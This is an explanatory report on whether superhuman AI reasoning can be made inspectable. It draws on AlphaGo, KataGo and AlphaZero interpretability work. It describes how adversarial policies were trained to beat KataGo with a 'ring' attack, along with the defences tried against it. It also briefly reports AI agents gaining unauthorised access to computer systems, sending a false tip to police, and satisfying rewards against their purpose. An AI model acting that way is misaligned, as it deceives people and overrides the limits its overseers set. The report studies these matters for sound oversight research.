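# The interface problem: can AI reasoning that people cannot follow still be inspected?

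## What is the interface problem?

The interface problem is the difficulty people face when an AI system proposes a plan, design, proof or recommendation that works, or appears to, for reasons they cannot follow. It arises from superhuman optimisation, meaning a machine search for the best option that is wider or deeper than any human search. People must accept, change or refuse the proposal, but they may have very little basis for that decision even if they keep the formal right to make it.

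A well-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players normally learn to press from the fourth line, because pressing from the fifth gives the opponent solid territory along the edge. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of the program, says on Google Arts & Culture that it went against all conventional teaching. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About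 a hundred moves later, Hassabis writes, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

Google estimated that Lee's move 78 in game four, which won him that game, was just as unlikely as AlphaGo's move, so rarity alone does not make the case interesting. But people could ask Lee what he had been aiming at, while AlphaGo produced an estimate of its chance of winning and no reason that a player would recognise.

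The match also made it harder to judge a strange move in the usual way, by asking a stronger player. After the first game, the Go software author Kierulf (2016) wondered in *Four More Games* whether an expert who called AlphaGo's move 80 "slack" had misjudged it, or whether the program had. During the second game, according to a remark by Hassabis in the American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point, while the commentators could not tell who was ahead. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan points out in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that the famous move 37 did not win that game by itself, since expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. He then asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could now verify the commentators. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives a partial answer by analysing the game with the independent engine KataGo.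 KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move, but its agreement does not explain why the move was good.

The term "interface problem" comes from *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for extended reality, the headsets and glasses that overlay or replace what the wearer sees. Piumsomboon mentions AlphaGo's surprises and expects comparable systems in science and engineering to propose solutions that are useful but hard for people to justify or even interpret. The danger then lies partly in the system's power and partly in "loss of the ability to understand, contest, and appropriately rely on proposals". The argument takes up two paragraphs near the end of a long paper, and Piumsomboon reports no experiment to support it and acknowledges that the framework's propositions are for others to test. It is a useful statement of the problem but not evidence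 that the proposed remedies work.

### Understanding, contesting and relying

Understanding a proposal means seeing why it should work. Contesting it means disputing some part of it and having the objection taken into account. Appropriate reliance means accepting machine proposals when they are right and refusing them when they are wrong. A good explanation does not guarantee all three abilities, although they usually occur together.

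Professionals who study with a Go engine often no longer understand why it chooses a move. Michelle Kim reported in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026 that even top players do not understand all of AI's moves (quoted on a chess forum by towforce, 2026, in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*). These players can still try a move they prefer and see how the engine replies. Long experience also teaches them in which kinds of position the engine's judgement deserves more weight than a human's.

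A person can lose the ability to contest a system's output while keeping the other abilities. Suppose a hospital pharmacist works with a system that recommends doses from a printed formula and the weight on the admission record. She understands the system completely and knows to disregard its recommendation for a patient who has lost ten kilos since admission. But she cannot correct the weight and get a new recommendation, so the next pharmacist sees the same wrong dose.

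People can rely on a system too much or too little even when they understand its explanation and are free to refuse its proposals. Piumsomboon, drawing on older research into automation, warns of both over-trust and under-trust, and says that a single failure in an immersive system can make trust collapse. The right overall level of trust is not enough to prevent bad decisions. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are right. Someone who accepts them all decides correctly 90 times. Someone who accepts 90 at random, to match the system's record, decides correctly only 82 times on average, because she accepts 81 of the right ones and refuses just one of the wrong ones. To do better than blind acceptance, a person has to refuse more wrong proposals than right ones, which takes information about the particular proposal as well as the system's general record.

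People may not notice which ability they have lost. In a 2026 post, *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a Go teacher estimates that about half the students at an online school had consulted an engine in at least one game, even though the school's league had no ratings or prizes. Students who admitted it said that they had kept control of their play and could still think and improve for themselves. The teacher believes they had absorbed very little and would have been lost without the engine's answers. The teacher acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns cheating in a hobby. But the students could refuse any move the engine suggested, and this did not make them good judges of what they understood.

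### What the three principles would have to become

Piumsomboon's remedy is to strengthen three principles that the framework applies to all AI assistance: transparency, adaptivity and negotiability.

Ordinarily, transparency requires a system to show its reasoning and uncertainty, so that users can predict its behaviour. For superhuman reasoning Piumsomboon moves the target from explaining the answer to making the "decision structure" legible. The decision structure consists of the constraints, trade-offs, alternatives and uncertainties on which a proposal depends, as distinct from the search that produced it. For a Go move it would include the moves that came close, the replies that would spoil the plan, and the engine's confidence in each line. Much of the search could stay dark. (The framework's "Advisor" role, which sets out options and trade-offs, is a version of this for everyday decisions.)

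An adaptive system normally gives more or less help as the user's competence changes. Here it must also adapt what it displays, because no one can take in a whole decision structure at once. It has to determine what to show now, what to show later, and when high stakes call for more evidence.

Negotiability is the user's power to endorse, decline or override. Piumsomboon calls it the "core safety valve" when a system can discover options that people would not, and names several devices for providing it. At a veto point, nothing proceeds unless a person with authority agrees. Staged commitment means carrying out a plan in steps and leaving the irreversible ones until people know more. A contestable assumption is a stated premise that people can dispute, and revising it changes the proposal. The framework's "Agentic Worker" role already includes a veto, since it carries out delegated tasks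 only after approval.

Piumsomboon acknowledges that constant disclosure and frequent requests for confirmation interrupt people and add to their workload. Immersive displays could also make a proposal seem more authoritative while hiding its assumptions, although Piumsomboon hopes that space, sound and touch might help people grasp several trade-offs at once.

The ideas behind the interface problem are mostly old. Piumsomboon traces the idea of partnership to J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 described a "man-computer symbiosis" of complementary strengths, and to Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed to augment human problem-solving with technology. Piumsomboon's sources for the worry about control are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Linus Lee, who writes online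 as thesephist, had already joined these two lines of thought in 2022. Lee argued that a person without the right interface to superhuman intelligence will be as powerless as a mathematician without modern notation. Interface design is therefore a problem of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

The analogy is incomplete because mathematicians devised their notation for ideas they already had, or nearly had. Go offers it modest support. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse in August 2026 about why KataGo became popular. Morse explains that earlier engines reported only the chance of winning. KataGo also estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game, and players immediately found it more useful for study than any earlier engine.

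### Three kinds of opacity

A better display helps only if it suits whatever stands in the way, and at least three different things can.

Sometimes nobody has read the reasoning. For example, an AI system might work overnight and leave forty pages of notes in plain English, and its owner might read only the last line. Any competent person could follow those notes, so the solution is to read them, or at least a sample.

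In other cases the reasoning is too long to read. A delivery van with twelve stops can visit them in 479,001,600 different orders. A dispatcher could easily compare any two, but at one order a second she would need about fifteen years to get through them all. A summary might help, as might a second program that repeats the comparison.

The hardest case is reasoning that uses concepts people lack, and such reasoning need not be long. Google DeepMind says that one of AlphaGo's two neural networks, the "value network", predicts the winner. It turns a whole board into that one prediction, and it need not use concepts that Go players have names for. Morse's account of a more recent match suggests how much this can matter. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's leading player, was given a head start worth about 18 points and beat KataGo by two games to one. In Morse's opinion, Shin calculated better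 than KataGo in all three games. But he could work out two quite different continuations, see himself ahead by seven to nine points in both, and have no way to tell which was better. KataGo's advantage was its judgement, which Morse attributes to "a sort of black box" that combines information from every point on the board.

That is one teacher's reading of three games, but if it is right, it is a problem for Piumsomboon's version of transparency, which would leave the search hidden and show people the trade-offs. Where a network's judgement settles the trade-off, the display can show people a number but perhaps nothing that explains it. Move 37 probably involved both obstacles, since AlphaGo examined many continuations and used its networks to judge where they led. Shortening the list of continuations would have dealt with only the first.

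### Intelligible, checkable, inspectable

People often use "intelligible," "checkable" and "inspectable" interchangeably, so this report gives each a fixed meaning. A proposal is *intelligible* if a competent person can follow and explain it in a reasonable amount of time. It is *checkable* if a reliable test can show whether it is right or wrong, even if nobody understands how the system found it. It is *inspectable* if people can ask questions about it, test the answers, and change what they do based on those answers.

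The delivery van is enough to separate them. Suppose a program prints an order for the twelve stops and gives the length of the round as 61 kilometres. The dispatcher can add up the distances on a map, so the figure is checkable. Why the stops should come in that order may remain a mystery to her, in which case the plan is not intelligible. Nor is it inspectable, because a sheet of paper answers no questions. (Her addition also leaves open whether a shorter round exists. That is a separate claim, and it needs a stronger test.)

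Suppose she now has a screen that lets her move the school to the front of the round. When she does, the program returns 66 kilometres, and she confirms the sum. She sends the van that way because the school locks its gate at nine. She has inspected the proposal and changed it, but she understands the original order no better than before. A proposal can also be intelligible without being checkable. She can easily follow "Serve the new housing estate first, because in ten years its residents will be our best customers", but she has no test she could run this morning to find out whether it is right.

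Go players got something close to the dispatcher's screen after the Seoul match. The commentary on game five in DeepMind's *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning at several points, such as 56% after White's move 26. It also discusses alternatives that professionals raised. For a different jump by Black, it gives AlphaGo's response, which was to sacrifice a stone and then squeeze. Anyone can lay that sequence out on a board and look for a flaw. The sequence is more useful than the move alone because, as a reader commented on the essayist Henrik Karlsson's website, slight changes in the surrounding stones can change which move is best, so a move on its own gives little idea of where else it would apply. By the definition above, though, the commentary does not make the game inspectable, because the answers came after the game ended, when they could no longer change how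 anyone played it.

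## Why does losing understanding matter if the machine is usually right?

There is a good case that losing understanding does not matter. People already rely on many things they cannot explain, and they are usually right to. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Patients who waited for a full explanation would have gone untreated. Similarly, few people who rely on weather forecasts could reproduce the calculations behind them. Carter also observes that chess players trust engines, even when a move makes no sense to them, because the engines are unquestionably better than they are. If a machine is right more often than the best available human, refusing its advice for lack of an explanation means making more mistakes.

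But these cases have other things going for them. Metformin came out of a long chain of human work, which Carter traces from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. By the time a doctor prescribes it, people have seen what it does in a great many bodies. Forecasters get their feedback quickly, since by tomorrow evening it has either rained or not, and they collect thousands of such verdicts under similar conditions. And a single mistake usually does limited harm, such as a wet coat or a lost game. (A missed hurricane is another matter, which is why people board up their windows for hurricanes that will probably miss them.)

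A proposal from a superhuman search may have none of this. Suppose a system recommends releasing engineered mosquitoes throughout a river basin to end malaria there. Nobody has done this before, the results will take years to appear, and nobody can recall the mosquitoes.

### How sure is sure enough?

A little algebra shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose that accepting a right proposal gains B, compared with refusing it, and accepting a wrong one loses L. If p is the chance that this particular proposal is right, accepting it gains on average

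pB − (1 − p)L.

That is greater than zero only when

p > L / (B + L).

If a correct proposal gains as much as a wrong one loses, accepting the system's proposals is worthwhile on average when it is right more than half the time. If a correct proposal gains 1 and a wrong one loses 50, the system has to be right more than 50/51 of the time, or slightly more than 98%. A system that is right 95 times in 100 would be a very good adviser in the first situation, but in the second, accepting 100 of its proposals would gain 95 and lose 250.

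This rule does not depend on understanding. Someone who has no idea why a proposal would work should still accept it if p is high enough. So defenders of unexplained machines are right in principle, but the difficulty is determining p.

A system's overall success rate can be a misleading estimate of p, because an average can hide failures in the cases that matter. Suppose a system has made 1,000 proposals and 990 were right. It was right in all 980 routine situations but in only 10 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate of 0.99 exceeds the required 0.98, but for the next unfamiliar situation the record supports a p of about one half. People can correct for this only if they know which situations are unfamiliar to the system, and those may not be the ones that look strange to a person.

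Even a record with no failures has to be long to show that a machine is reliable. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 51 with 95% confidence takes 152 successes in a row, all in cases of the same kind. Ruling out a rate of about 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A forecaster can build up such a record within a few years, but nobody can do so for a decision that comes up only once.

The search also makes p harder to estimate. A wide search compares a huge number of options and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores contain errors, the winner is more likely than most options to have a score that is too high. Because of this effect, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse, a system's scores can be accurate on average while the proposals it selects are systematically worse than their scores suggest.

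Finally, a success rate may measure something other than correctness. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. A program can win very often and still play wrong moves. The paper studies this difference in Connect Four and Chomp, which are simple enough for an exact solver to judge each move. Go has no such solver, so a special opponent had to be built to find a superhuman Go program's bad moves.

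### How superhuman Go programs lost to bad players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues built that opponent for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their target was KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it trained only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could query KataGo's network for an evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's inner workings. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

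With its search switched off, KataGo lost 99.9% of games to the first attacker because it passed too early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained another attacker against the patched program. This one got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring and then captured the whole ring.

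The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits" a move, where a visit is one step in KataGo's search through possible continuations. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. The attack still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move even on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

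Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

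Two details bear directly on p. First, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game, and often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured. Piumsomboon's remedy is to show people a system's uncertainty, but here that would have reassured them until it was too late. Second, enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. The positions that expose it almost never came up, so three years of public use provided very little evidence about how KataGo would handle them.

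Repairs have reduced the weakness but not eliminated it. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after it was trained further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second had an attacker and a defender take turns improving over nine rounds. The third replaced the usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained or retrained an attacker against each defence.

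| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version also had a new weakness, unrelated to rings: it repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of games at 512 visits, but fewer against deeper search. The nine-round defender did best in some respects. One newly trained attacker beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096. In general, Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack but could not stop new ones, most of which were further versions of the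 ring.

That should temper a more encouraging result. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), mixed the two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games by the original attacker, which earlier defences had also coped with. KataGo gained a transformer network in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it misreads complicated fights less often, but nobody appears to have published an attack trained against it. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still handle poorly.

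Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and a player whom nobody is trying to exploit can still trust KataGo in ordinary positions. The attacks work because someone searched for the rare positions in which the program fails. People will also search for failures in systems whose advice moves money or directs the police. And Go should have been an easy place to avoid such failures, because the rules are fixed, the set of legal moves is narrow, and the program plays far above human strength.

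### What can go wrong besides a wrong answer

The ring attack shows one harm, an error that nobody notices in time. Lost understanding can also lead people to accept a good solution to the wrong problem, become irreversibly dependent on the machine, or live under decisions that nobody can justify or answer for. These harms need different remedies, although people tend to treat them as one. A higher success rate reduces some of them much more than others.

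Understanding helps people catch errors. An amateur watching KataGo lose its ring could have seen the danger, because human players learn to handle these shapes easily. But understanding is only one way to catch an error. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, who was arrested in July 2025 while babysitting at home in Tennessee, after AI linked her to a bank fraud case. She spent more than five months in jails there and in North Dakota before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. An early check on whether the police had the right woman would have helped her more than an explanation of how the software worked. The risk of undetected errors is therefore little reason to insist on understanding where a reliable test exists and people use it, but a strong reason where no test exists or the only test is to act and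 see what happens.

A wrong objective is harder to catch, because the proposal may pass every test. Suppose a hospital asks a scheduling system to shorten the average wait in its emergency department. One doctor is on duty and six patients arrive together. Five need ten minutes each, and the sixth, who has chest pains, needs an hour. If the doctor sees her first, the average wait is 67 minutes. If the doctor sees her last, the average is 25 minutes, but she waits 50. The system will put her last because that gives the shortest possible average, and anyone who checks the average will confirm that it does.

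Better optimisation does not fix this and may make it worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that AlphaGo's move 37 came from training that rewards high-scoring strategies without human precedent. The same creativity can find solutions that satisfy a reward as written but defeat its purpose. A success rate measured against the stated objective will not reveal this problem. The remedy does not require people to follow the search, but the hospital's staff do need to know that the system minimised the average and gave no weight to how ill anyone was.

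### Dependence

In *Automation Without Understanding*, a July 2026 essay about mathematics in the United States, Park (2026) worries about a model that is "right often enough to become indispensable". An institution that cannot do without the system has lost much of its power to refuse. Park calls indispensability without intelligibility "a dangerous bargain", because people need expertise to find a fault or take over the work, and that expertise takes years to acquire and cannot be produced on demand.

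The acceptance rule shows how an institution could reach this position through sensible decisions. B is the gain from accepting a right proposal and L is the loss from accepting a wrong one, both compared with what people would do if they refused it. Take the earlier case, with B at 1, L at 50 and a threshold of 0.98. Now suppose the staff who could do the job themselves retire, which makes refusing the machine 25 units worse. Accepting a right proposal now gains 26 compared with refusal, while accepting a wrong one loses only 25, so the threshold drops to 25/51, or 0.49. The machine is no better than before, yet the institution is now correct to accept proposals that are as likely to be wrong as right. To avoid this, it would have had to count the loss of its own abilities as a harm from the start, when each decision to accept still looked fine.

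How far this is actually happening is less clear. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that handing skilled work to machines degrades institutional expertise, and calls AI systems a "death sentence for civic institutions". Park is more specific. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park blames this mainly on budget cuts and restructuring, with the thought that machines can do the mathematics as a contributing excuse, so it is weak evidence that reliance on AI destroys expertise. Chess points the other way, since Carter notes that today's top grandmasters, who study with engines constantly, are stronger than any earlier generation. (Whether using AI wears away an individual's skill is a separate question.)

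Depending on a system can be acceptable if enough people keep the ability to diagnose it and do without it for a while. Most people could not restore an electricity supply, and they manage because some engineers can. Park gives an example of why diagnosis takes expertise in the subject as well as in computing. Researchers trained a small neural network on modular arithmetic, the kind used on clock faces, and worked out that it was turning addition into rotation around a circle. They could see this only because they already knew the mathematics.

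### Who answers for the decision?

The harms discussed so far all come from bad outcomes, present or future. The objection from legitimacy would apply even if every decision turned out well. Rost develops it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026) by imagining a superintelligent system with binding authority over some limited matter, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend the system, and Rost assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

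One of Rost's tests is public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that political power is legitimate only if the people subject to it could reasonably accept the grounds for its use. People cannot judge grounds that they cannot follow. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the access or tools to see, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they could see in full and still not follow. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, was only opaque, because its model was simple but its developer claimed it as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing if they received warnings about its limitations. Disclosing the model would have solved the problem of opacity, though the court did not obtain disclosure. Rost thinks nothing comparable would solve incomprehensibility.

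The other test is non-domination, which comes from Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Rost argues that a superintelligent authority would dominate people however well it behaved, unless they could effectively contest what it did. A legal right to override it would not be enough if nobody could tell when to use that right.

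Rost takes seriously the reply that a good record might be all the justification an authority needs. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. This works fairly well for central banks. Few citizens can follow monetary policy, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and eventually replace them. If a bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still check its results and replace its governors. With a superintelligent system, Rost argues, these safeguards would weaken together, since each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance. The system might also change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and shape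 the measures used to judge it.

Rost addresses an obvious weak point in this conceptual argument, which is that a theory requiring people to understand those who govern them is bound to rule out a governor they cannot understand. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed results when applied to existing institutions, so it is not rigged. This only partly answers the objection, because all those institutions are human. Someone who believes that good results are enough to make power legitimate will also not accept the test of public reason. Rost's better reply to that view is that even good results need an independent judge. The argument also concerns an AI that gives orders. A system whose proposals people can refuse is a milder case, though less so as refusing gets harder, for the reasons Park gives.

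The problem is more immediate for accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal site Lawfare in November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. They open with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's internal agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to computer systems at the AI platform Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. After such incidents, people need to establish what the agents were doing and who could have foreseen it. If nobody can, the developer may truthfully say that it does not know, and the injured party has little to take to court. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) fear that people without special access, support or knowledge will be unable to contest decisions involving AI. They regard private lawsuits as a critical check on AI, especially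 where governments do not act.

Public bodies have a further duty to explain their decisions. The Dutch tax authority spent most of the 2010s using a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* uses the case to argue that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when AI contributes to them, even where AI makes that harder. A parent who loses a benefit is entitled to know what in her own claim led to the refusal, and hearing that the system is right 99.9% of the time doesn't tell her that. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. "Your declared income was over the limit" would be enough, if it is true and is the actual reason the claim failed.

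### A double standard?

A fair objection is that humans do not meet this standard themselves. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why, and she may unknowingly make up the reasons she gives afterwards. Juries in many countries give no reasons at all. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that national security agencies already face only limited requirements to explain their decisions. If society tolerates this, demanding an explanation from a machine with a better record looks like prejudice, and people could die as a result.

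The reply works against anyone who wants a machine to account for every step of its reasoning. It is weaker against the demand for some way to question a high-stakes proposal, because people have other grounds for trusting human experts. They know roughly how humans go wrong, for example through tiredness, vanity or haste, but nobody expected a Go program that could beat every professional to lose a ring of stones that an amateur would have saved. Human experts also make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion is worth having. Copies of one system share its flaws, and even separately built systems may share some. The ring attack was trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People using the method by hand have since beaten several more. A doctor can also lose her licence, which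 gives her a reason to be careful that has no clear equivalent for a program.

Some agencies already explain too little, but that is a poor argument for adding to their failings. The Miller Center treats their secrecy as a problem that AI makes worse, partly by shifting power from the agencies' lawyers to engineers.

Holding people and machines to the same standard would still let us use many machines we can't explain. Doctors accepted metformin without knowing how it worked because people had tested it for so long. A chemist with an excellent record must put her next drug through trials whether or not she can explain how it works, and a regulator could require the same trials for a drug that a machine proposed.

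## Can superhuman reasoning be put into terms people understand?

Some plans cannot be tried out beforehand. Nobody can release engineered mosquitoes into a river basin for a week and then take them back, so the people deciding would very much want an explanation of why the plan should work. They may be unable to follow the AI's reasons only because they lack some facts, which someone can teach them, or the reasons may be beyond any human being, however well taught. Several writers have argued that superhuman reasoning will be beyond people even with teaching. But they mostly prove only that people could not have predicted the reasoning, or would not see at first sight that it was any good.

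### The air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people cannot foresee all the strategies open to it. This is usually because the agent is cleverer than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play equally well by making those moves. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system less competent than people overall can also surprise them if it searches where they find it hard to look.

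An agent with *strong* cognitive uncontainability is unpredictable, and it also knows facts that people do not, which it can use to form strategies they would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. For example, people in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand why someone might run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would do anything, because it depends on physics they had never learned.

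The example is persuasive, but it works only because nobody explains the sketch or switches the machine on. An air conditioner squeezes a vapour until it is hot, lets the heat escape outdoors so that the vapour turns to liquid, and then lets the liquid evaporate, which takes heat from the room. A visitor from our century could demonstrate the heating with a hand pump and the cooling with a wet cloth, and a waterwheel could drive the compressor. So a good plan can look pointless to people who lack a few facts, but it doesn't follow that nobody could teach them those facts. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence would have abilities that people could not grasp even after watching them at work, as a chimpanzee presumably cannot grasp an air conditioner. (Teaching does take time, though. If the lesson takes a month and the decision is due tomorrow, the plan might as well be beyond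 human understanding.)

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the point about Deep Blue into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof covers only prediction, and people can understand answers they couldn't find themselves, as most do when they read the solution to a crossword clue they gave up on. Yampolskiy also grants that people can often predict the outcome a clever system will reach, since Deep Blue's developers knew it would try to win even though they didn't know what moves it would make.

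Yudkowsky accepts that strong uncontainability depends on the domain. No agent can be strongly uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because a person who knows the basic strategies can always get a draw. The arguments on each side, which Yampolskiy quotes, depend mainly on how well people know the domain. Human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and ways of exploiting it have often surprised people, so a superintelligence would probably find more of them. In chemistry, people know the rules precisely enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

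A simple task can still have a complex domain, because the relevant domain is everything the system can affect. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. For the mosquitoes, the domain includes the genetics, which people know fairly well, but also the ecology of the basin and the reactions of everyone who lives there.

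### Two claims of impossibility

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the boldest case against explanation. "Unexplainability" means that, for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. "Incomprehensibility" means that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. These definitions are nearly equivalent, but Yampolskiy argues for the two claims differently.

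The argument for unexplainability begins with a mortgage. A neural network weighs a hundred facts about an applicant and refuses the loan. If the bank reports all hundred facts with the network's weights, it has handed over a copy of the model, which explains nothing to the applicant. If it reports the two most important facts, it has left out 98 others that contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have gone the other way. Yampolskiy then treats an explanation as a lossless compression of the decision: something shorter than the data and model that produced it, but with all the relevant information. A counting argument shows that such a thing need not exist. There are 2^N strings of N bits, but the number of shorter strings is only

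1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1.

That is one too few, so no method can give every string a shorter version of its own.

The counting correctly shows that some strings have no shorter version, but it gives no reason to think that an AI system's good decisions are among them. A random string is hard to compress because it has no pattern, whereas a plan that works usually works because of some pattern in the world.

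The standard of 100% accuracy is a bigger problem because it conflates truth with completeness. Suppose the bank runs the same application again with a deposit £4,000 larger, and the network approves it. The explanation "With £4,000 more, this application would have passed" is entirely true and the applicant can act on it, although it leaves out nearly everything the network did. Yampolskiy's conclusion is plausible for complete explanations of large networks. But people seldom give one another complete explanations either, as he acknowledges when he notes that they cannot explain how they recognise faces.

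He also considers letting the AI make only those decisions that it knows it can explain, but rejects this because the system would then miss the best decisions, which might itself be unsafe. That is a real drawback, but sometimes the restriction would still be worthwhile. For example, an unexplained plan with a 97% chance of gaining 1 and a 3% chance of losing 50 loses 0.53 on average. Another plan might gain only 0.8 if it is right, but be one that engineers can follow well enough to remove most of the mistakes. If that raises its chance of being right to 99.5%, and the possible loss is still 50, it gains about 0.55 on average.

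Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that a perfect explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. A chess program can explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be any length and complexity, so some must be too long for anyone to survey. Engineers could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, and people could read any line of it without understanding the whole. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand ideas that require an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high.

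Some proofs are too long for a human lifetime, but the claim that these will include the proofs behind useful decisions is an assertion. So is the barrier at an IQ of 250, since IQ scores rank people against other people and no test assigns one to an idea. People also get around the limits of a single mind by dividing the work, as engineers do when they build an airliner that none of them understands in full. Yampolskiy himself exempts narrow systems in restricted domains, again using tic-tac-toe as the example, and describes a spectrum from the completely explainable to the completely unexplainable. Where a given system falls on that spectrum has to be determined by experiment.

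### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best-known experiment used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not know, and then teach them to some of the world's best players.

They looked for these ideas in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between taking in a position and choosing a move. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If z is the list of activations for a position and v is the direction, the dot product v · z scores how strongly the concept is present.

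To find a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines that it had considered and rejected. They required that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. (If the plan was to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.) Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to make most of its entries zero and keep irrelevant information out. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because those were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late.

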